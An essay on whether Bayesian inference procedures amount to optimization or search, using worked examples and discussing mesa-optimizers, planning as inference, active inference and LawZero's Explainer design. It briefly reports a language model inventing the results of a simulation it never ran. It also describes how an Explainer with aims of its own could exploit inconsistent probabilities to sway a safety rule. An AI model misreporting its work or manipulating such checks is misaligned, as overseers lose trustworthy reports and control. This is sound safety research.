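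If search means generating candidates, scoring them and favouring those that score high, the Metropolis rule does all of this. What separates it from ordinary search is the effect of more running time. A route planner with more time may find a faster route. A Metropolis program with more time gets closer to spending 80% of its steps on A and 20% on B, and once it has reached those proportions, it does not go on to favour A more strongly. (Lowering a setting called the temperature would change this.)

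The rule works for any non-negative function with a finite total, not only a prior times a likelihood. If someone supplied a function that scored plans by their results, the same code would produce mostly high-scoring plans. Whether the rule serves only an epistemic objective therefore depends on the function it receives.

Some sampling methods avoid the repeated choices. Importance sampling draws hypotheses from a distribution that is easy to sample from and gives each draw a weight, equal to its target probability divided by its probability under that distribution. If a program picks A and B equally often, each draw of A gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each draw of B gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In 1,000 draws, about 500 of each, the weights add up to about 800 for A and about 200 for B, which are the right proportions. Ko and Domke's correction step, which reweights samples from their network's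 output, is of this general kind. According to Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, the method's weakness is that a few draws often end up with nearly all the weight when there are many unknowns.

Metropolis sampling has practical problems of its own. It works poorly when the proposed steps are too small or too large. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas illustrate this with a standard bell curve and random steps of different variances. Steps with a variance of 2.4 explore the curve well, but with a variance of 0.024 the program barely moves, and with 240 it rejects most proposals. It is also often impossible to tell whether a program has run long enough. Each step depends on the one before, so splitting the work among many processors is difficult.

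The Metropolis rule has a very short description, so pressure on a network to learn short algorithms would seem to favour it. But a network that can take only a few dozen steps before answering has little room for a long random walk. The objection that search takes too much computation therefore also applies to this kind of inference.

### Regression from a few examples

Regression means predicting one number, y, from another, x. For in-context regression, the query contains a few example pairs followed by a new x, and a network has to predict the matching y. A network that does this for any set of pairs needs a general method.

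Suppose each y equals an unknown weight w times x, plus random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and so does the prior for w. The query contains two points, (1, 2) and (2, 3). For a bell curve, the logarithm of the probability falls with the square of the distance from the centre. The log posterior of w is therefore a constant minus half of

(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + w².

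The first two terms measure how badly w fits the points, and the last comes from the prior. Multiplying out gives 6w² − 16w + 13, which equals 6(w − 8/6)² plus a constant. So the posterior is another bell curve, with mean 8/6 (about 1.33) and variance 1/6.

Both numbers have a simple source. The 8 is the sum of x times y (1 × 2 + 2 × 3), and the 6 is the sum of the squares of x (1 + 4) plus 1 for the prior. In general,

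w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ),

where λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. This is the ridge regression formula, which many people use without thinking about posteriors at all. They want the line that fits best, and they add a penalty of λw² to discourage extreme weights. Without the penalty, the weight here would be 8/5 = 1.6. The Bayesian derivation gives the penalty a meaning: it represents the prior belief that w is probably near zero.

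The posterior gives a variance for each prediction as well as a fitted line. For a new point at x = 3, the prediction is 3 × 8/6 = 4. Its variance is 9 × 1/6 for the uncertainty about w plus 1 for the noise, or 2.5 in total.

A program can calculate the mean of w by computing both sums over all the points at once and dividing the first by the second, or it can update the sums one point at a time. After (1, 2), the sums are 2 and 2, so the mean is 1. After (2, 3), they are 8 and 6, so the mean is 8/6. Neither method tries out possible values of w or measures how well any of them fit. Ko and Domke's network also adds up contributions from the prior and the observations, but it learned in training what each contribution should be.

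Gradient descent gets to the same answer by a different route. It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill on a loss. If the loss is half the expression above, its slope at w is 6w − 8. With a step size of 0.1, each new guess is

w − 0.1(6w − 8) = 0.4w + 0.8.

Starting from zero, the guesses are 0.8, 1.12 and 1.248. Each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to 8/6.

This is a borderline case. The program keeps one current guess for w and a rule for changing it. It never lists different values of w and picks the one with the best score. Someone reading the code might find only "multiply by 0.4 and add 0.8", with no sign of a loss. On the other hand, the rule exists to reduce a loss, and the program's final answer is the value of w with the lowest loss. Hubinger and colleagues also call gradient descent an optimizer when it trains a network from outside, so it would be odd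 not to call it one when it runs inside a network. Conjecture treated language models' ability to do linear regression as a possible early example of direct optimization inside a network, since the models might be running something like gradient descent.

Even if this counts as optimization, the objective is epistemic, since the loss measures only how well a weight fits the points and the prior. The best weight, which is at the posterior's peak, is also the posterior mean here because a bell curve is symmetrical. If the posterior were lopsided, finding its peak would not give its mean.

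The direct calculation and gradient descent give the same output once gradient descent has taken enough steps, so a network's correct answers can't show which method it uses.

### From probabilities to decisions

Computing a posterior is often only the first step in solving a practical problem. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that Bayesian reasoning is easier to place in AI systems when designers separate prediction from decision making. A language model predicts, while an agentic system, which can take actions such as running programs, also has to decide what to do. They propose a separate controller that keeps probabilities for the facts relevant to a task, updates them as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result.

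In one of their examples, several AI agents write and check a piece of code, and a controller tracks the probability that the code will pass all its tests. Suppose this probability is 0.8, and another check, which would catch any fault, costs 1 unit. If releasing faulty code costs 10 units, the expected cost of releasing it now is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the controller should run the check. If faulty code costs only 3 units, the expected cost is 0.6, so the controller should release it. The best action changes, but the probability is 0.8 in both cases.

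Losses matter only when someone makes a decision. A procedure that stops at the posterior does not need to represent them, and a different user could combine the same posterior with different losses. Choosing actions does not require a posterior either. As Papamarkou and colleagues point out, many reinforcement learning methods optimize for high rewards without tracking the probabilities of different hypotheses.

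However, this separation depends on the design. A single trained network could compute probabilities and weigh costs in the same layers, and its designers might not be able to tell the two computations apart.

### How much search is involved

All of these algorithms rely on a model that someone has supplied. Sum-product needs the network of variables and their probabilities, the Metropolis rule needs a function to evaluate, and ridge regression assumes a straight line and a particular kind of noise. A neural network that answers questions in English has to work out for itself which variables matter and how they are related. The algorithms above don't perform this step, which might involve search even if the final calculation does not.

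These examples show that an algorithm can be general and short without being a search. Sum-product is both, and it doesn't select a candidate. Sampling differs from search only in degree, since the program evaluates candidates and tends to move towards the better ones. Whether regression differs from search depends on which method produces the answer. The table compares these algorithms with the car's route planner, which is clearly a search.

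| Procedure | What is general about it | Does it hold an objective? | Does it score candidates? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-product | The same operations work on any tree of variables | No | It gives every state a weight, but does not select among them | A probability for each state |
| Metropolis sampling | The same rule works for any suitable function | It uses a scoring function, normally prior times likelihood | Yes, but it sometimes moves to a worse one | Samples in proportion to their posterior probability |
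| Ridge regression by formula | The same sums work for any set of examples | No | No | The posterior mean, and the variance if needed |
| Ridge regression by gradient descent | The same update rule works for any set of examples, with a suitable step size | Yes, a loss, though perhaps only through its slope | It adjusts one guess without comparing a list | An approximation to the posterior mean |
| Route planner | The same method works on any map | Yes, travel time | Yes, and it keeps the best | The fastest route it has found |

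## The view that inference is already optimization

Some researchers doubt that inference and optimization are different. In the online discussion of the surveillance-video argument, one commenter imagined a predictor that models the world as a network of variables, like the one with the boiler and the radiators, and answers questions by passing messages. The commenter wrote that message passing is "arguably" an optimization algorithm. If it is, a network that learned message passing during training would be a mesa-optimizer, but the commenter's predictor would not be if its algorithm was written by people, as it presumably was.

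One researcher made a similar point in an exchange about language models, saying that training on text already finds a mesa-optimizer, which picks up patterns from whatever text it is reading. Another participant preferred the term "mesa-induction", since "mesa-optimizer" suggests a system with aims. The researcher was happy with the new term and had not meant to imply agency, but still regarded induction as "a restricted type of optimization".

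The mathematics of inference gives this view a good deal of support.

### The posterior as the belief with the lowest penalty

Bayes' rule can also be written as an optimization problem, in which every possible belief gets a penalty and the posterior is the belief with the lowest penalty. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) traces this form back at least to 1975, to work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan. *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* (2022) also cites Zellner, who in 1988 interpreted Bayes' rule as the optimal way to process information.

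A belief q is any way of dividing 100% among the hypotheses. Its penalty is

J(q) = KL(q || prior) − (average log likelihood under q).

The second part is large if q gives weight to hypotheses that explain the evidence badly. The first part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. For two distributions q and p,

KL(q || p) = sum of q × log(q/p) over all the hypotheses.

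This is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes it as the average extra surprise for someone who believes p when outcomes follow q.

For the boiler, with its 40% prior for being off and a cold radiator as the evidence, the penalties for four different beliefs, using natural logarithms, are:

| Probability that the boiler is off | Distance from the prior | Misfit with the evidence | Total penalty |
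|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| 40% (the prior) | 0 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 57.1% (the posterior) | 0.060 | 0.297 | 0.357 |
| 100% | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |

Keeping the prior ignores the evidence, while being certain that the boiler is off moves too far from the prior. The posterior is the best compromise. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) has a short proof that this always happens. The penalty can be rearranged into

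J(q) = KL(q || posterior) − log Z,

where Z is the total probability of the evidence, here 0.7. Nothing about q can change Z, so the only way to reduce the penalty is to bring q closer to the posterior. The lowest possible value is −log 0.7, or 0.357.

This form is useful because a program can calculate J without knowing Z, which is often the hardest part of Bayes' rule to compute. According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), KL is the only measure in a broad family, the f-divergences, with this property. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) gives two more advantages. A program can look for the lowest penalty among simple distributions only, as variational inference does, and it can follow the penalty downhill towards the posterior.

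Let q be the probability that the boiler is off. The slope of the penalty is log(q/(1 − q)) − log(4/3). A program that starts at 0.5 and moves against the slope with a step size of 0.2 goes to 0.558, then 0.569, then 0.571, which is very close to 4/7. This program is doing Bayesian inference, and anyone who counts gradient descent as optimization should count it as optimization too. The view that inference is optimization is therefore correct for programs like this one.

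A program that computes a posterior need not be an optimizer. Bayes' rule gives 4/7 by dividing 0.4 by 0.7, without evaluating any other belief. Many ordinary calculations also have answers that minimize something. The average of 2, 3 and 7 is 4, which is also the number with the smallest total squared distance from them: 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, compared with 17 for either 3 or 5. A calculator that adds the three numbers and divides by three gets this answer without searching for the minimum. The right answer to any calculation minimizes some penalty, because we can define a penalty that is 0 for that answer and 1 for every other. If that were enough to make a program an optimizer, every program that calculates something would be one.

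### What message passing minimizes

Message passing has a penalty of its own. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss connected it with a quantity from physics, the Bethe free energy. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, write it as

F = sum over tables of KL(q_a || f_a) + sum over variables of (d_i − 1) × H(q_i).

Each f_a is a table of numbers in the model, such as the prior for the boiler, and q_a is a local belief about the variables in that table. d_i is the number of tables that include variable i. The entropy H measures how spread out a belief is. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

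Once someone has found the radiator cold, two tables involve the boiler, the prior (0.4, 0.6) and the message from the radiator (1, 0.5). The formula compares the belief about the boiler with each table separately, which counts the belief's entropy twice, and the entropy term removes the extra copy. This leaves exactly J(q), so the Bethe free energy is lowest at the posterior, as it is on any tree.

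On a network with loops, there may be no overall belief that matches all the local ones. Suppose the local beliefs about three switches are that each is on half the time and that every pair is always in opposite positions. The beliefs about any two pairs agree about the switch they share. But three switches with two positions each can't all differ from one another, so no overall belief matches these local ones. The formula still gives these beliefs a value, which is one reason message passing can go wrong when there are loops.

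When the messages stop changing, the resulting beliefs are always at a stationary point of the Bethe free energy, where its slope is zero, so the commenter's "arguably" was reasonable. But the algorithm never calculates the free energy or checks that it has fallen. Each node multiplies and adds the numbers it has received, then sends on the result. On a network with loops, the messages may never settle. Gradient descent with a small enough step size, by contrast, reduces its loss at every step. The free energy helps explain why the algorithm works, but the program doesn't store it as an objective.

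### From sums to maxima

Even so, a small change to the algorithm turns it into a search. Suppose that nobody has touched the radiator yet. There are three possible situations:

boiler off, radiator cold: 40%

boiler on, radiator cold: 30%

boiler on, radiator warm: 30%

Sum-product gives a 60% probability that the boiler is on. If the algorithm takes maxima instead of sums, the radiator's message changes from (1 + 0, 0.5 + 0.5), or (1, 1), to (max(1, 0), max(0.5, 0.5)), or (1, 0.5). Multiplying by the prior then gives scores of 0.4 for off and 0.3 for on, so the program reports that the boiler is off.

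Both programs give correct answers. The boiler is probably on, but the most probable single situation is one in which it is off. The second program compared complete situations and selected the one with the highest score, so it searched.

There is also a smooth path between the two. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, describe both as ways of choosing a belief q over complete situations to maximize the same kind of expression. With a temperature T added, it is

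(average log probability under q) + T × H(q).

Without the entropy term, the best choice is to put all the weight on the most probable situation. The entropy term favours spreading the weight out. At T = 1 the best q is the ordinary posterior, and at T = 0 it is the single most probable situation. In between, each situation's weight is proportional to its probability raised to the power 1/T. As the temperature falls, the weight on "boiler off" rises:

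| Temperature | Weight on "boiler off" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 1/2 | 47% |
| 1/3 | 54% |
| 1/10 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

The same setting, which a programmer can change by editing one number, turns a sampler into something close to a maximizer. In the weather example, model A had a posterior of 0.8 and model B had 0.2, so the odds were 4 to 1. At a temperature of 1/10, the Metropolis program raises that ratio to the power of 10, giving odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The program still always moves from B to A, but it now moves from A to B about once in a million steps instead of a quarter of the time. It behaves almost exactly like the hill climber, and its forecast for rain falls from 26% to 10%.

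Dropping the KL term from the penalty J puts all the weight on whichever hypothesis fits the data best, as *Generalized Variational Inference* explains. Someone reasoning this way would take a cold radiator as proof that the boiler is off, no matter how rarely the boiler is off.

In all these cases, the program searches for the hypothesis that best fits the evidence, with or without the prior. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the top hypotheses but does not change the objective. A weather program run at a temperature of 1/10 would make worse forecasts, but it would not be more likely to output a forecast because it persuades people to stay at home.

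### Planning as inference

Planning is a harder case, because an inference procedure can recommend actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Suppose a traveller can reach the station by taxi or by bus. The taxi gets there in time for the train 90% of the time, and the bus 10%. A friend has no idea which she took, then hears that she caught the train. The posterior probability that she took the taxi is

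(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and for the bus it is 0.1. Now suppose the traveller does the same calculation before she leaves, assuming that she will catch the train and asking how she got to the station. The numbers are the same, but they now amount to advice to take the taxi. Researchers call this method planning as inference. The goal enters the calculation as if it were a piece of evidence.

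After computing the posterior, the traveller still has to pick the action with the highest probability to plan well. If she instead chose at random according to the posterior probabilities, she would catch the train 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Always taking the taxi would raise this to 90%.

With several decisions in a row, the difference can affect which action looks best. Suppose she could instead travel home by air. Her flight leaves from gate 1 or gate 2 with equal probability, and a board at the airport shows which. If she goes to the right gate, she gets home 90% of the time. If she goes to the wrong one, she never does. The train gets her home 60% of the time. (For simplicity, suppose she is sure to reach the station or the airport in time.)

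An ordinary posterior calculation treats her later choice of gate as random. Flying then succeeds 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, so the posterior favours the train by 0.6 to 0.45, or 57% to 43%. Looking for the most probable successful journey also favours the train, since a successful flight through a particular gate has a probability of 0.45. So does choosing the best list of actions in advance, because whichever gate she commits to will be wrong half the time. But she can read the board before choosing a gate, so flying actually succeeds 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the train.

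The correct calculation takes a maximum over the gates, because she can choose her gate, and a sum over what the board might show, because she can't choose that. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that this mixture separates planning from the usual kinds of inference. In their framework, all of these methods use the same term for the rewards and for how the world responds to actions, and differ only in their entropy terms. In ordinary inference, uncertainty about both actions and events raises the score, while in planning only uncertainty about events does, so leaving the choice of action open brings no benefit.

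If nothing in the world is random, the most probable successful course of events is also the best plan. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the effect of randomness on 5,000 small artificial planning problems. When events were highly random, their approximate planning algorithm chose better actions than even exact versions of the other methods. When there was little randomness, two of the exact methods did better than the approximate planner. The researchers also built a problem in which an agent could reduce its need to react to events, but only by losing reward. Their algorithm left the need to react as high as possible and earned a reward of 1. A competing method that could not plan to react made the problem more predictable and earned 0.33.

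This result supports both sides. Planning is a kind of variational inference, and the changes needed to get from one to the other are small, but they are still necessary. A model of the boiler contains no rewards and no actions to maximize over, and computing its posteriors more accurately will not add them.

A general-purpose inference procedure may not need any change to give useful advice. If it can answer almost any question, it should be able to answer "Assuming the traveller caught the train, how did she get to the station?" The person who asks supplies the goal, and the answer still depends only on the evidence and the question. But a person or another program could ask many such questions and act on the answers.

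### Objectives over beliefs and objectives over outcomes

The main reply to the view that inference is already optimization is that an objective over beliefs is not an objective over outcomes. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, is a good test of this reply because it tries to explain perception and action with closely related mathematics, which makes it the strongest candidate for merging beliefs and goals.

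In Levine's account, an active inference agent chooses its beliefs by minimizing variational free energy, which is the same as the penalty J. It chooses its actions by minimizing a different quantity:

(expected surprise at future observations, judged by the goal) − (expected information gained).

The goal is a probability distribution over observations that gives high probability to those the agent would like to have. Suppose an animal's goal distribution gives 99% to being warm and 1% to being cold. The surprise is then −log 0.99, or about 0.01, when the animal is warm, and −log 0.01, or about 4.6, when it is cold. In Levine's example the animal has a coat, so it puts the coat on to reduce its surprise. Its belief that it is cold may already be accurate, and improving that belief would not make it warmer.

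So there are still two objectives, even though both are about surprise. Levine describes perception as changing the belief to fit the world and action as changing the world to fit the goal. Philosophers have long distinguished beliefs from desires in this way. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, report a debate over whether predictive models can do without the distinction. Some researchers treat everything in the mind as one class of expectations. In Wilson and colleagues' view, active inference preserves the distinction because posteriors represent what the agent takes to be true, and separate prior preferences represent what it wants. Nuijten and Lukashchuk's mathematical model has the same separation, since it multiplies an ordinary model of the world by additional "goal priors" on future states and observations.

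Active inference also shows that the effect of a score depends on what it is used to choose, not just on what it measures. Suppose an agent used its own predictions as the goal distribution and had no interest in gaining information, so that its only aim was to avoid surprise. Levine points out that it would go to the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room. A score for accuracy is harmless when a program uses it to choose among beliefs about a fixed set of facts, but it becomes a preference about the world when an agent uses it to choose actions. Similarly, the information term gives the agent a reason to seek evidence, whereas a program that computes a posterior just uses the evidence it has.

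Three questions help to tell whether a procedure has worrying aims: what its candidates are, what their scores measure, and whether those scores depend on the effects of choosing a candidate.

| Procedure | Candidates | What the score measures | Does the score depend on the effects of the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on J | Beliefs about the boiler | Fit with the prior and the evidence | No |
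| Message passing with maxima | Complete situations | Probability | No |
| A program that reports the best way to catch a train | Ways of travelling | Chance of success | It depends on what the journey would achieve, but not on what reporting it would cause |
| An agent that avoids surprise | Actions | Predictability of what it will observe | Yes |
| A medical program that wants the patient to return | Probabilities to print | Chance that the patient comes back | Yes |

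The travel program is the hardest to classify. It performs goal-directed search, since its candidates are plans and it scores their results, but it scores only the results that the query covers. If telling thousands of travellers to take a taxi would cause a traffic jam, the program would still recommend the taxi unless someone had included that effect in the query.

### Which disagreements are only about words

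Much of this dispute depends on the definition of optimization. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* counts a process as search only if it picks the best of several candidates, so message passing with maxima qualifies but ordinary message passing does not. *Searching for Search* quotes a much broader definition from Alex Flint, under which an optimizing system moves predictably towards a small set of targets from many starting points, even when disturbed. Message passing on a tree fits this definition because it settles on the same posterior even if it starts with arbitrary messages and a few are corrupted along the way.

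The two sides can agree about everything the program does and still differ over whether to call it optimization. *Searching for Search* makes a similar observation about image classifiers, which narrow a huge variety of images down to one label each. This is optimization in a sense, but it doesn't seem to be the kind that worries people. The exchange about "mesa-induction" was also partly a disagreement about words.

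The choice of words matters if someone changes definitions in the middle of an argument. If inference counts as optimization, a network that learned only message passing would be a mesa-optimizer, so it would be easy to show that training produces mesa-optimizers. But that would give no reason to expect the network to pursue red doors, or anything else. The worry about hidden goals applies only to networks that score outcomes, and a network doesn't score outcomes just because we call its inference "optimization".

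Even if everyone used the same words, they could still disagree about some things, including how easily a trained network could move from inference to planning. In a hand-written program, the move may take a changed operation, a lower temperature or a reward term. If a network's layers already computed posteriors, training it to act might mostly reuse those layers, and planning could appear quickly. The resemblance between inference and planning would then matter in practice, although something in training would still have to favour the change. The mathematics alone doesn't show how likely this is, because a short edit to a formula may require a large change to a network's parameters.

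People also disagree about whether an objective over beliefs can be enough for a reasoner with limited time. The boiler and weather examples have so few hypotheses that a program can consider them all. On harder questions, it has to skip most of the possible calculations. The participant who suggested "mesa-induction" thought that reasoning well under such limits involves some agency in principle.

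## Whether hard queries and limited computation force inference to search

Message passing finds exact posteriors on a small tree without any search. Most questions that people care about involve far more variables, and a network has to answer them with limited computation. Some researchers think that inference under this limit requires search, or even agency, although exact inference may not.

The participant who suggested the term "mesa-induction" held a mild version of this view, and thought that reasoning well in limited time involves some agency. Induction means extending a pattern found in the evidence. A language model that reads "red, blue, red, blue" and predicts "red" is doing induction, even if that sequence never appeared in its training data. A network that has learned to do only this does mesa-induction. If the participant was right, the agency could come from the difficulty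 of computing some posteriors, the need to choose which calculations to do, or the benefit of gathering more evidence.

### A safe with a million settings

Suppose a safe has 20 switches, each of which can be up or down, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings opens it. All settings are equally likely beforehand. Someone has opened the safe, and a program must work out how likely it is that the first switch was up. The program has the wiring diagram and can use it to check whether any single setting opens the safe.

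Bayes' rule is easy to apply here. The likelihood is 1 for the right setting and 0 for every other, so the posterior puts all its weight on the right one. Once the program has found that setting, the probability that its first switch is up is either 100% or 0%. But finding it takes about 524,000 traces on average, and each failed trace barely changes the probability. After 1,000 failed traces, all with the first switch up, it has fallen only from 50% to 49.95%.

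A program that tries switch settings and stops at the first one that works is searching. Its candidates are the settings, and its objective is how well each one explains why the safe is open. The program could instead trace every setting and add up the results. That involves no selection, but it takes twice as long on average, and with 40 switches it would take about a trillion traces.

The search would be unnecessary if each switch worked its own bolt, because the program could then check the switches one at a time, and 20 checks would be enough. So the number of hypotheses does not by itself show that a query needs search.

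### What the hardness proofs establish

Computer scientists have proved that the difficulty with the safe is general. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the main results. In 1990 Gregory Cooper showed that exact inference in networks of variables is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A network of variables can encode any logical puzzle, much as the wiring of the safe does, so a fast method for computing every posterior would solve every logical puzzle quickly. Most experts believe that no such method exists.

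Rough answers do not avoid the problem. Suppose a program could quickly estimate the posterior for any switch to within 0.4. Since the true value is 0 or 1, an estimate below 0.5 means the switch is down and one above 0.5 means it is up. Twenty estimates would reveal the whole setting. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard in general. Randomized algorithms do not help either, unless fast ones exist for every problem in NP.

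If several settings open the safe, finding one is not enough to compute the posterior. Suppose 12 settings work and the first switch is up in nine of them. The posterior probability that the switch is up is 75%, but a program that stopped at the first success would report 100% or 0%. The program has to count the solutions or estimate the proportion with the switch up, and theorists believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted types of logical puzzle he studied, though some types allow efficient counting.

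Search can help estimate how many settings open the safe. A standard method adds random conditions one at a time, each of which about half of all settings satisfy, and after each addition searches for a setting that opens the safe and meets every condition so far. If solutions run out after about ten conditions, roughly 2¹⁰, or 1,000, settings work. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* argues that a subroutine that solves any NP problem instantly would provably simplify only one class of approximate inference, in which the answer must be within a given factor of the truth with high probability. This is probably the best theoretical evidence that a good search routine is useful for inference, and not just an alternative to it.

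However, these proofs concern the worst cases. In 1997 Dagum and Luby published a fast approximation method for networks without extreme probabilities. It requires a fairly small ratio between the highest and lowest probability that an outcome can have, depending on its causes. A radiator that is warm 50% of the time when the boiler is on and never when it is off has an infinite ratio. If a faulty valve left it warm 5% of the time with the boiler off, the ratio would be 10. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle to fast approximation.

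To see why, suppose the safe were so unreliable that the right setting opened it 60% of the time and any other setting 40%. Finding the right setting would take just as long, but the program would not need to find it, because an open safe would be such weak evidence that the posterior for the first switch would stay within a millionth of 50%. Many weak clues can still add up to near certainty, however. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* makes the related point that even if nobody can avoid the worst cases, methods that remove unnecessary complexity from a particular problem are still worth having.

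NP-hardness is also an obstacle to search. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that finding the single most probable explanation is intractable in general too. On the hardest queries, a search would not finish within a network's fixed budget, so the network gains nothing from it. For a safe with 100 switches, the best answer within the budget is 50%. On easy queries, learned shortcuts like Ko and Domke's network may be enough. Search is most useful on queries of intermediate difficulty, where no shortcut works but a search can still fit within the budget.

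*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested how language models perform inference with more or less computation. In an easy problem, the evidence excluded two of four hypotheses. Without written reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it identified the most probable hypothesis but gave the wrong probabilities. With reasoning, it applied the correct formula and got the exact posterior. On a harder problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro set up the right model and recognized that no exact calculation was feasible, then made up the results of a random simulation it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its posterior was about as good as the best available. Extra computation helped, but the models used it to apply a formula and to sample, and neither method has to select a single hypothesis.

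### Choosing which calculations to do

Even when no single calculation is a search, a reasoner with limited time has to decide which calculations are worth doing, and thinking about that decision is called metareasoning. Russell and Wefald, in a 1989 abstract reproduced on the Chess Programming Wiki, treat each step of a game-playing search as a decision, like an action in the world. They defined the value of a computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes as the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for computing. A reasoner should pick the computation with the highest value, and stop when none has a positive value.

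The same idea works for a program that only has to answer a query. The improvement is then the expected fall in log loss, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A 50% answer to a yes-or-no question has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a certain and correct answer has none. Suppose the program can afford only one more step. A long calculation should save 0.30 nats and takes 10 units of computing, while a short one should save 0.20 nats and takes 2. At a price of 0.02 nats per unit, the long one is worth 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and the short one 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. The short one is better, although it tells the program less. The choice depends on the price:

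| Price per unit | Value of the long calculation | Value of the short calculation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.18 | Long |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Short |
| 0.12 | −0.90 | −0.04 | Stop |

Valuing each step as if it were the last can make a program stop too early. Suppose the answer is "yes" if two long sums are both even or both odd. Working out one sum leaves the probability at 50%, so if each sum takes 5 units of computation and the penalty is 0.02 per unit, that step is worth −0.10. Working out both saves 0.69 nats for a penalty of 0.20, a net gain of 0.49, but a program that looks only one step ahead would never start. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the one-step rule never continues when the best possible rule would stop.

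A network that learned to compare calculations in this way would be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But its candidates would be calculations, and the score would measure only the accuracy of the answer and the computing used. Hay and colleagues contrast simulation with slot machines, where trying a bad option loses real money. The computing a simulated trial takes usually has nothing to do with how good the simulated action is. Simulating a plane crash takes no more computing than simulating a safe landing, so the score gives no reason to avoid simulating crashes.

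Limited computation does not force a network even to compare possible calculations. The comparison itself takes computation, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of calculations is intractable, although a little metareasoning can be better than none. Designers can also do much of this work beforehand. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Wefald had a method for precomputing parts of the metareasoning, so that a program could estimate the effects of a calculation with little computation. Training could similarly give a network fixed habits about what to calculate, which would be amortized metareasoning with no comparison at run time.

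*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to the reasoning that language models write out. Models may not estimate this value well by themselves. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemma-4-31B-it reached the exact posterior and then checked it repeatedly, which a program that valued its computations correctly would not have done.

However, the score used in early metareasoning was not purely epistemic. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) used metareasoning to control probabilistic inference in medicine. Its example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator quickly. If she is not, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. A program is calculating the probability of respiratory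 failure, and every second it takes delays treatment.

Suppose doctors should use the ventilator if the probability is above 30%. The program's current estimate is 80%, and more computing would move it to either 65% or 95%, with equal chances. The extra computing would reduce expected log loss by about 0.08 nats. But it wouldn't help the patient, since the doctors would use the ventilator either way, and the delay could harm her. A program that follows Horvitz and colleagues' rule stops immediately and reports 80%.

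That is sensible behaviour, and 80% is an honest estimate. But the program's decision about when to stop now depends on what happens to the patient. So the part of an inference procedure that manages its computing can introduce a score over outcomes, even if the part that calculates probabilities has none.

### The Explainer

LawZero's design gives the job of choosing what to think about to a separate learned model, the Explainer. Suppose the query is whether a bridge will close tomorrow. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can first consider a latent statement, meaning one whose truth it has not observed, such as "there will be a storm tonight". If it gives the storm a probability of 30%, and thinks the bridge has an 80% chance of closing in a storm and a 10% chance otherwise, the answer is

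0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

Averaging over every relevant statement would take far too long, so the Explainer proposes a small set and can suggest how the statements depend on one another. The system can average over several such sets. The Predictor supplies all the probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for computational efficiency, "not an independent source of truth". For a mathematical conjecture, the latent statements might form a sketch of a proof, which could justify much more confidence than a first impression. During training, if the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must propose the truth of that claim as one of the latent statements, so the Predictor learns to estimate whether claims are true as well as who makes them.

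This arrangement is closer to sampling than to search, because the system averages over the candidates the Explainer generates instead of keeping the one with the best score. Finding a good proof sketch may still take a lot of search, either when the Explainer runs or during its training.

If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, averaging over any latent statement gives the same answer, by the law of total probability. If they are inconsistent, the answer can depend on which statement the Explainer proposes. Suppose it proposed "there will be maintenance work" instead of the storm, and the Predictor gave that a probability of 20%, with a 60% chance of closure if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The probability of closure would then be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. If a safety rule applied to any probability above 25%, whether it was triggered would depend on the statement chosen.

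An Explainer with aims of its own could exploit such inconsistencies without changing any probabilities. LawZero's training objective penalizes them, so a well-trained Predictor should leave little to exploit. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests today's leading language models for this kind of consistency, reports that earlier research found language models violating even simpler rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 100%. A second protection is that people can read the Explainer's proposals, unlike the calculations inside a network.

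### Experiments and tools

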